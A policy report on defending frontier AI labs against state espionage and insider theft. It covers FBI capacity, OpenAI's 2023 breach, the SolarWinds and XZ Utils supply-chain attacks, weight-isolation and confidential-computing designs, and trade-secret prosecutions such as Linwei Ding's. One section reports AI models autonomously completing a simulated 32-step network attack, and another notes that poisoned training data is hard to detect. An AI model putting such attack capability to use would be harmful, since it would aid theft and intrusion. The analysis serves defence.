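Since a lab cannot gather this information, supporters of closer cooperation want the government to share more of what it knows. In a memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused organisations based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models through distillation. He said the government would tell AI companies what it knew about these campaigns (Eadicicco 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). The Chinese embassy said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies". The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions on them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

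This information could help a lab close suspicious customer accounts, but not find a dishonest employee.

The second commitment, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is broader. The memorandum, dated 5 June, gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These "may include" threat intelligence, joint tests of AI systems, better security for data centres and help with personnel vetting. The 120 days ended on 3 October, three days after OpenAI employees found the recorder.

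Government help with vetting could matter most, since a screening firm cannot tell a lab that an applicant's former business partner works for a foreign service. But the memorandum allows agencies to give this help without entitling companies to it. A lab needs cleared staff to receive classified intelligence, and the Privacy Act restricts what agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents. A lab that rejected someone on an official's advice could also struggle to defend the decision in court if it could not disclose the reason.

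The paragraph on partnerships does not name the FBI, the agency that would normally take a lab's report about an employee. The bureau could still take part, but a lab could have one government contact who warns it about threats and another who investigates them. Jensen Huang's statement that he never received a defensive briefing suggests that the two do not always share warnings.

Labs already share some information with each other and with the government. Meserole told Congress that the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying AI capabilities. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share. Sharing a list of phishing addresses is fairly safe, but sharing a list of engineers not to hire would be dangerous, since competitors who agree not to employ someone may break antitrust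 law, and a false entry could end an innocent person's career.

### How many agents the FBI can spare

A referral to the FBI is useful only if the bureau can investigate it. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (October 2026) reported that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts, and that several offices had halved the number of squads. NPR relied on five anonymous sources, who said that managers had moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration, and that more than 1,500 special agents had left since January 2025. New recruits have replaced some of them, but the bureau still has over 650 fewer agents than it did then.

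*FBI teams that investigate foreign espionage hit by cuts, NPR finds* (Lucas, 2026) reports cuts to the bureau's counterintelligence teams. The FBI replied, "This is false". A spokesperson said the bureau had a robust counterintelligence operation and had expanded its task forces to more than 1,500 people, including staff from other agencies and local police. Kash Patel has claimed record numbers of arrests of spies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which NPR could not verify. The reporter said his sources knew of no order from Patel to cut counterintelligence work, and attributed the shortage to Patel's other priorities.

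The two accounts partly concern different things, since a task force can grow by borrowing police officers while the FBI's own squads lose experienced agents. There is also some independent evidence that the bureau has reassigned agents. Data released in October 2025 by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, showed that nearly a quarter of all agents were spending at least half their time on immigration, according to The Independent's *A quarter of FBI agents are now assigned to immigration*. But the data do not show how many of those agents came from counterintelligence, so the 50 to 60 per cent figure still relies on five unnamed people.

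The FBI will probably help a lab quickly when there is a hidden recorder and a suspect with a plane ticket, as it did for OpenAI. It will probably offer less help if the lab has only a vague worry about an engineer's new friend. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that watching one suspected Russian spy around the clock takes a lot of people, and that a good case may end quietly in an expulsion rather than an arrest. The bureau may therefore want to keep watching a suspect while the lab wants to stop losing its research.

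### OpenAI's intrusion in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Cade Metz reported the incident in The New York Times in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

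According to that report, the executives did not consider the theft a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They kept the theft from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. OpenAI had no general legal duty to report a theft of design ideas to the FBI, and a referral might have brought publicity and months of requests for records. Nobody has publicly shown that the executives were wrong about the hacker.

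The executives' reasoning was still weak. They used the lack of known ties to a foreign government as a reason not to ask the FBI, but OpenAI lacked the investigative powers to look for such ties. It could see what the hacker had opened and perhaps which addresses and tools they had used, but not who was paying them or whether they later sold what they had taken. The FBI had the powers that OpenAI lacked, and might have recognised the same addresses from another investigation.

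The executives should have reported the breach to the FBI even if they guessed correctly that the hacker was acting alone. Breaking into a company's systems is a federal crime whoever does it, and the FBI investigates lone hackers as well as spies. A lone hacker can also sell what he steals to a state. If the executives had been 90 per cent sure that this one had no such buyer, they would still have been accepting a one in ten chance that a foreign government was reading their researchers' discussions, to avoid the inconvenience of calling the FBI.

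After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with his description of its security and had dealt with the incident before he joined. Five people told reporters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. The same article reports that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. OpenAI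 replied that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

By October 2026 the company had changed how it handled uncertainty about an attacker, and it took the recorder to the FBI without knowing Alfozan's motive. That decision was easier than the one in 2023 because the company had a physical bug and a named suspect. A lab could make harder cases easier by requiring its security team in advance to report any theft of unpublished research to the FBI within a day, regardless of whom it suspects.

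## Whether a private lab can withstand a top-tier state operation

A lab can report a break-in to the FBI only if it notices one. The most capable intelligence services often get in through a supply-chain attack, in which the lab itself installs the intruder's tools as part of a product it trusts. Defences against such attacks are slow and inconvenient, and experts disagree about whether a private company can adopt enough of them.

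### Two attacks through trusted software

In 2019 intruders broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. They placed a program on the company's build server, which turned Orion's source code into the finished product. Whenever a build began, the program swapped one source file for a version containing a back door, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020. The back door stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting an outside server for instructions. The intruders then exploited about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. FireEye, a security company among the victims, discovered the back door in December 2020. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it.

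The second attack targeted XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts pressed the tool's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a back door, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. The script that activated the back door was in the release package but not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door 34 days later because logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

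Labs can defend against attacks through outside software packages by pinning, or freezing, the approved versions. If a lab also waited 60 days before approving new releases, it would not have installed the bad version of XZ Utils. The same wait would only have delayed installation of the SolarWinds back door, which went undetected for more than eight months. Waiting also leaves known flaws unrepaired, so urgent security fixes need faster approval.

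Staff can audit a package's code before approving it. Orion's customers could not do this because SolarWinds did not publish the source code. An audit of XZ Utils' public repository would have missed the malicious script, which was only in the release package.

Reproducible builds would have been more useful in both cases. In a reproducible build, two independent machines produce identical files from the same source code. A clean second machine at SolarWinds would have produced a different file from the compromised one. Likewise, a copy of XZ Utils built from the public code would not have matched one built from the release package. But if the source code is malicious, both machines will produce the same malicious program.

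A software inventory lists every component and version in use, including components inside others. It would not have prevented either attack, but when Freund published his discovery, a company with a good inventory could have found its affected machines in minutes.

### Tampering with hardware

An intelligence service can also alter equipment before it arrives. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA) opening parcels of network equipment, installing implants, and sending the parcels on to the customer.

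To catch this, a lab can X-ray components, test them electrically and check that their firmware (the software built into a device) is signed by the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues also want labs to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Suppose a lab tests 300 chips from a delivery of 10,000. If an intelligence service has altered 100 of the 10,000, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If it has altered only five, the chance is about 14 per cent. The test must also detect the alteration, which is hardest when someone made it during manufacture.

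Separate procurement channels make it harder for an intelligence service to choose which machines to alter. The lab can buy through intermediaries so that sellers don't know which servers will hold model weights. It can also use different suppliers for different systems. Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea of using different suppliers to links between sites, where traffic would pass through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it. However, few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a lab has little choice of supplier for its most important hardware.

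A study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, found that many other critical data-centre parts come mostly or only from China, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* (2025). One attack, costing as little as $20,000, could reportedly put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. This claim concerns sabotage rather than theft, and outsiders can't check it because the public version of the study withholds the details. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage labs from buying Chinese components.

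### Cutting the network off

The SolarWinds back door needed an internet connection to receive instructions. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting a lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, and keeping the models in even more isolated "weight enclaves" within it. A back door on that network could not contact its operators, who would need an insider or some other physical route to get anything out.

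Researchers would find this network much harder to work on. They could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. The secure areas would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times. Each enclave would occupy a single building and have no network link to the others, so large transfers would travel on encrypted disks. A lab training one model at several sites might have to exchange results by disk once a day, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this would be feasible.

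New data still have to come in, and these can also carry attacks. Staff would hold the data in a separate area until software and, where necessary, people had checked them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned.

The network would also have no public-facing systems. A lab could use it to protect an unreleased model, but would have to run the model somewhere less isolated before selling access. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the most valuable models eventually to earn more by doing research inside the lab than by serving customers, but a lab that depends on subscriptions today cannot assume the same.

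RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the easier problem of running finished models securely without also developing new ones. The design uses data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says organisations could build such centres today with proven technology. But it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because they would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access.

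### Keeping weights unreadable to administrators

Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator with full control of the server may then be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the server's operating system cannot read.

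Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a lab can release the decryption key safely. As the protected area starts up, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it is about to run and signs the hash with a key built in at manufacture. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to the protected area. If an administrator has changed the program, the hash will differ and the weights will stay encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for dangerous models, a lab might keep the weights encrypted in this way from the start of training, so that its own staff never have direct access to them.

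One unprotected backup would defeat the method, as would a program that the lab approved without noticing that it could leak the weights. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract what none would reveal alone. The hardware is not ready for the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial products generally do not claim to withstand physical attacks.

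The table gives rough judgements of what each defence costs and whether it also hinders an insider.

| Defence | Cost in time and convenience | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Code audits and pinned versions | Hours or days of waiting for new outside code | Hinders planting malicious packages, but not copying files |
| Reproducible builds | Months of engineering, then a second set of build machines | Exposes secret changes to a finished program, but does not limit copying |
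| Software inventories | Little once automated | May reveal unapproved tools |
| Hardware verification | Slower deliveries and specialist testing | May expose tampering by staff before installation |
| Separate procurement channels | Higher prices and more administration | Limits what any one buyer can tell a service |
| Isolated networks | No internet access or wireless devices, and little remote work | Strongly limits the removal of files, but not of ideas in someone's head |
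| Encrypted computation | Harder debugging and research on a model's internals; years of waiting for suitable chips | Stops most administrators from reading weights, but not people who can approve leaky code |

Isolation and encrypted computation would help a lab most against insiders, but they are also the two most disruptive defences. The software checks are much easier to adopt, but they would have done little to hinder Linwei Ding.

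### What level the labs have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 Substack commentary, rates frontier AI companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. It credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including a rule that machines run only approved programs. Anthropic's limits on outbound data only partly meet SL4, because the company enforces them through the network and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

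This judgement may be generous. RAND meant SL3 to stop insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by employees with access to systems that process weights. The same commentary lists basic mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured system revealed information about its Mythos model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake involved weights, which a company can protect well even if it is careless with other assets.

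RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) could make such judgements easier to check. It sets out 262 controls against 31 techniques for stealing weights. RAND thinks a lab could implement the controls within six to 12 months. A lab that reported how many of them it had implemented would tell outsiders much more than OpenAI's general statement that its security covers nation states.

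SL5 is much further off. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at the labs does not reach it. The task force thinks labs will probably be able to automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the task force's target date for SL5 is no earlier than that. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Lisa Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with the labs to test the design.

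### What takes years or a government

Buildings and chips with the right security features built in take the longest to put in place. A data centre built without shielding or secure zones may be impossible to upgrade. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone, told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" for this reason.

A company also cannot buy some of the best equipment. Thiergart and colleagues mention a class of NSA-certified encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories, both open only to the government and its contractors. They want secure areas built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for their own secret facilities. But no agency would inspect a private lab's rooms by default, so the lab's own security chief would certify them, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that would give real assurance. They also doubt that private vetting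 can detect an agent trained by a foreign service, even with the detailed disclosure forms and interviews they propose.

The government has begun to write guidance. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, compares threats to AI data centres with existing protections and makes basic recommendations. The agency took comments on it until 25 September. The recommendations are voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that earlier NIST documents later became requirements in federal contracts. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends more direct help, including a small pilot to find out what a highly secure data centre would cost and an NSA programme to help labs detect threats.

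### Whether AI makes small groups more dangerous

RAND grades attackers by their people and money, and those grades will become misleading if AI can do much of the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in May. Meserole told Congress that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex AISI simulation.

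The improvement from three to six successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of progress by itself. Two equally good models, each with a 45 per cent success rate, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But even three successes show that a model can carry out a long attack without a person choosing each step.

A simulation of this kind usually has no security team to cut off the intruder, so a model can make noisy mistakes and try again. One such mistake at a real company might end the operation. The simulation's designers have also made sure that at least one route to the target exists, which may not be true of a well-defended lab. Taking over an ordinary company network also does not show that a model could steal weights from an isolated network.

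By RAND's figures, ten professional hackers at OC3 working for six months put in 60 person-months of labour, while an OC4 team of 100 people working for a year puts in 1,200. AI would have to make each of the ten hackers about 20 times as productive to match the larger team's labour, and they would still lack the infrastructure and legal protection that a state provides. AI models can't intercept a parcel or meet an engineer in person, so the OC grades should remain more useful for supply-chain tampering and HUMINT than for hacking.

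AI also makes some defences less useful. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it at ten hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. If that is roughly right, waiting 60 days to install an update has become much riskier. Labs can use their newest models to look for flaws in their own software before outsiders get access to those models, but someone still has to fix the flaws.

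### Government control or a higher price for the attacker

Some people doubt that any private lab could resist an OC5 operation. They can argue that only a government-run facility would have the necessary clearances, counterintelligence staff and legal powers. Competition makes the problem worse because a lab that isolates its researchers may fall behind one that doesn't. A government could avoid this by imposing the same restrictions on every lab.

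Many specialists take a less drastic position. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes a national effort to reach that level. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write that labs face state threats that "exceed what any single company can address alone". They want the government to pay for security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. That is a reason to look closely at their proposals for more testing and auditing, but it does little to undermine the point that a company cannot match a state's powers.

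Government control would not guarantee secrecy. The US Army fenced off Manhattan Project sites and restricted workers to the information they needed for their jobs, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, including security clearance applications. A government-run lab would have better tools for catching spies than a private one, but its employees could still leak secrets.

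The other side argues that a lab only needs to make theft take more resources than a state is willing to commit. RAND estimates that a leading state can mount many OC4 operations but very few at OC5, the most ambitious level. If a lab can stop OC4 operations, the state must either forgo the theft or use one of its few OC5 operations on the lab instead of another target.

Delay also reduces what the thief gains. IAPS puts China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that gap stayed the same, a model stolen eight months after its completion would be little better than what China could already build. But this reasoning assumes that each theft has to start from scratch. An intelligence service that spends two years getting into a lab may then be able to copy every new model as soon as training ends. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for longer than that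 gap, so a lab that relies on delay also has to keep searching for intruders already inside.

Making theft harder is probably enough to protect most of today's models from most states. It is less likely to protect a model that could automate AI research, because a state might give up several other operations to steal it, and even a few months' use could be very valuable. A private lab might still protect such a model's weights by keeping them on an isolated network, with government help on vetting and equipment, but nobody has yet shown that this works at full scale.

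The research ideas behind the model would remain exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the top two security levels, protecting these ideas would interfere with work even more than protecting the weights. A government-run facility would have the same difficulty.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important measure. They ranked two technical defences lower, with encrypted computation fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

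## Whether prosecution deters insiders and state operators

The threat of punishment could deter thieves whom a lab's own controls would miss, but only if they expect to be caught and convicted. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two main offences that US prosecutors can charge. Under the federal criminal code, theft of trade secrets (section 1832) covers stealing for commercial gain, and economic espionage (section 1831) covers stealing to benefit a foreign state.

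### What prosecutors have to prove

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Intended benefit | An economic benefit to anyone except the owner | Any benefit to a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent; knowing that the theft will have this effect is enough |
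| Harm to the owner | The thief meant or knew that the theft would injure the owner | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Failed thefts | Includes attempts and conspiracies | Includes attempts and conspiracies |
| Maximum for one person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Reuters reported these maximum penalties in its coverage of Linwei Ding's case. Both sections protect information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Model weights, code and unpublished training methods can qualify. A method that an engineer memorized can qualify too, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that the engineer took it.

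The espionage section applies to any ministry, company or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley. A private start-up in China does not qualify just because it is Chinese.

Before his trial, Ding challenged the section 1831 charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He ruled that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to the foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

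Under the law, someone who steals without orders from any government can commit economic espionage, but prosecutors have to prove what that person intended or knew.

### Why seven of Ding's 14 convictions fell

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each offence, one for each category of trade secret. On 29 January 2026 the jury found him guilty on all 14 after three hours of deliberation, Bloomberg Government reported. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted him on the seven espionage counts. A judge can acquit after a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have reached that verdict on the evidence.

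The acquittal depended on timing. Prosecutors based their case on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but the clearest evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese public bodies came from September 2023 onwards. Someone who takes files for himself and decides months later to offer them to a government does not have the necessary intent when he takes them.

To close the gap, prosecutors pointed to Ding's download of the files from his cloud account to his own laptop in December 2023. At a hearing in June, prosecutor Molly Priedeman called the uploads and the download "different means of committing the same crime", according to Courthouse News. Chhabria thought Ding had completed the theft by April. He also said prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

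Those sentences might not have been enough. MLex reported that Chhabria found signs that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the trade secrets, but no indication that he meant to give them to anyone in the Chinese government.

Judge Chhabria had let the same charges go to trial the year before, partly because of a memo from Ding's company about marketing to public universities and city governments. The two rulings are compatible because a judge deciding whether to dismiss charges assumes the prosecution's allegations are true. Even then, he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China's government rather than himself.

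If the acquittal stands, section 1831 will be hard to use against a self-motivated insider who turns to a state only after copying the files. An insider tasked by a state has the necessary intent when copying the first file, but prosecutors may have no record of the instructions. They can avoid having to prove that intent by charging only theft. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced an indictment of three San Jose engineers for conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. It did not list economic espionage, although prosecutors said confidential data had gone to Iran.

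### A year less a day

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the probation office for no more than six months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report. Ding's lawyers wanted three months of home confinement.

The requests were so far apart partly because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the defence said Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause one, so the proper range was zero to six months. Tying sentences to losses creates an awkward incentive for companies, because one that catches a thief before he sells anything may find it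 harder to prove a large loss than one that catches him afterwards.

The judge also ordered Ding to pay Google about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Soha both gave it as $2,500, but Mint, relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gave $25,000. The lower figure is more likely because Miller writes for a specialist legal news service and Soha's report matches hers, though the two may share a source. Either amount is small compared with the maximum of $250,000 per count.

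The day that kept Ding's sentence under a year may matter more than the fine. Under US immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year can count as an aggravated felony, which leaves a permanent resident with very few defences against deportation. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, and his lawyers said he might have to leave the country anyway.

The government is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, the Associated Press reported, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The constitutional ban on trying someone twice does not block the government's appeal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

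Prosecutors have a realistic chance of reinstating Ding's espionage convictions on appeal, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. Appeals courts decide for themselves whether the evidence was sufficient, and they must read it in the way most favourable to the jury's verdict. If prosecutors win, Ding will probably face a new sentence.

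His punishment was fairly typical for an engineer who stole from a Bay Area company. Xiaolang Zhang, who took secrets from Apple's car project, was sentenced to 120 days after prosecutors had asked for a year, according to MacDailyNews' *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced* (2024). Peter Kisang Kim, who consulted files from the chip company Broadcom while working for a start-up based in China, was sentenced to eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

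Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's self-driving car secrets before joining Uber, received an 18-month prison sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

Some thieves receive much longer sentences. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports that Chenguang Gong received 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology developed for the US government. Walter Liew, whose customers were Chinese state companies, received 15 years in 2014. An AI engineer thinking of taking files to a start-up has more reason to expect a sentence like Kim's than one like Liew's.

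### Court orders within days

A lab that has just discovered a theft usually cares more about recovering its files than about a prison sentence two years later. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let companies sue for trade secret theft in federal court. A company can immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which requires the defendant to stop using the secrets and hand over the copies. The judge can issue the order based on sworn statements and documents if the company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. To get a conviction, by contrast, a prosecutor has to persuade a whole jury beyond reasonable doubt.

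xAI used this law against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model. In a complaint filed on 28 August 2025, it alleged that he sold millions of dollars of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal account or device on 25 July, three days before he resigned. It said that he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying, and admitted it when the company questioned him in August.

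On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to surrender his devices and give the company access to his online accounts. She also barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its material had been deleted. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the allegations were true, and no trial had done so by February 2026.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost the first round. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint because it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets, though she let xAI file an amended version. A lab can therefore restrain a former employee quickly and still have no case against the new employer.

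The civil lawsuit over Levandowski's theft affected him much sooner than the criminal prosecution did. Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, sued Uber in February 2017. By May a judge had ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on laser sensors, and Uber dismissed him that month. A criminal court sentenced him in August 2020, more than three years later.

Criminal investigators can also obtain evidence quickly. The FBI searched Ding's home the day after Google referred the case, and it could have forced its way in if he had refused to open the door. A civil order, by contrast, depends on the defendant obeying it. The risk of contempt of court may worry an engineer who wants to keep working in California, but not one who has moved abroad.

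An injunction is also much more useful for recovering files than for protecting ideas. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and California law, a judge cannot restrict someone's new job merely because of what they know. Once Li had returned and deleted any files, xAI would have needed other evidence of a threat to keep him out of OpenAI's laboratories.

### Certainty and severity

Prosecutors argued that a long sentence for Ding would deter others in Silicon Valley. His lawyers replied that the publicity had already done so, since he would "never again hold a position of trust at a technology company". Chhabria did not accept that publicity was enough, and said a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow" from the standpoint of deterrence.

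Research on crime gives some support to the defence. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, found much better evidence that a high chance of getting caught deters crime than that longer prison terms do. A 2 per cent chance of five years in prison and a 10 per cent chance of one year both average 36.5 days in prison per theft, but on Nagin's reading the 10 per cent chance should deter more people.

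Longer sentences can deter crime. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, found that felony arrests fell by 17 to 20 per cent among people with two serious convictions under a California law that threatened them with at least 25 years in prison for a third felony. But the increase in sentence was very large, and those people had good reason to know about it, whereas few engineers could say what sentence a trade secret thief receives.

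Most of this research is about burglary, assault and similar crimes. Engineers who steal secrets often plan ahead and have well-paid careers to lose, so they may respond more strongly to both kinds of threat. For many of them, the worst penalty would follow from detection alone, because a lab can dismiss and sue a thief within weeks, whether or not a prosecutor takes the case. A lab can therefore increase deterrence on its own by detecting more thefts.

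No published study seems to have measured whether the Economic Espionage Act reduces theft. Such a study would have to count thefts before and after the law, including undetected ones. Prosecution numbers cannot replace that count, because a rise could mean more crime, better detection or a change in prosecutors' priorities.

Individual cases are weak evidence about deterrence. Ding began copying Google's files 21 months after a court in the same city sentenced Levandowski for stealing from the same company, so that sentence evidently did not deter him. A security interview in December 2023 did not deter him either, since he downloaded the files to his own computer afterwards. But engineers who considered a theft and decided against it leave no record, so Ding's case does not show that the law deters nobody.

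### The China Initiative and what staff will report

The chance of getting caught depends partly on reports from colleagues and from people who have received suspicious offers. Prosecutors' conduct can make both groups less willing to report.

The Department of Justice launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritise cases of economic espionage and other threats from China. It soon began charging academics over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Some of the others were still awaiting trial or were in China, so that share understates how well prosecutors did in the cases they could finish.

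Several prominent cases collapsed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his links with a Beijing university from NASA. A jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, after concluding that it could not prove he had to disclose the Chinese ties in question. Neither man was charged with stealing secrets.

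The department ended the programme the next month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said the programme had created a harmful perception of bias, though his review had not found that prosecutors acted from prejudice.

Before the initiative began, the law professor Andrew Kim had found warning signs in a sample of Economic Espionage Act cases, which he described in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018). The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17 per cent before 2009 to 52 per cent afterwards. About one in five defendants with Asian names was never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for those with Western names. The rise could reflect more theft for China or more suspicion of Chinese people. The difference in failed cases is harder to explain by more theft, although Kim had to infer ethnicity from names.

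Chhabria raised the same worry in Ding's case. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let it proceed, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no question about whether respondents would tell an employer about a suspicious approach. The results are therefore indirect evidence about reporting, and they come from academics rather than staff at AI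 labs.

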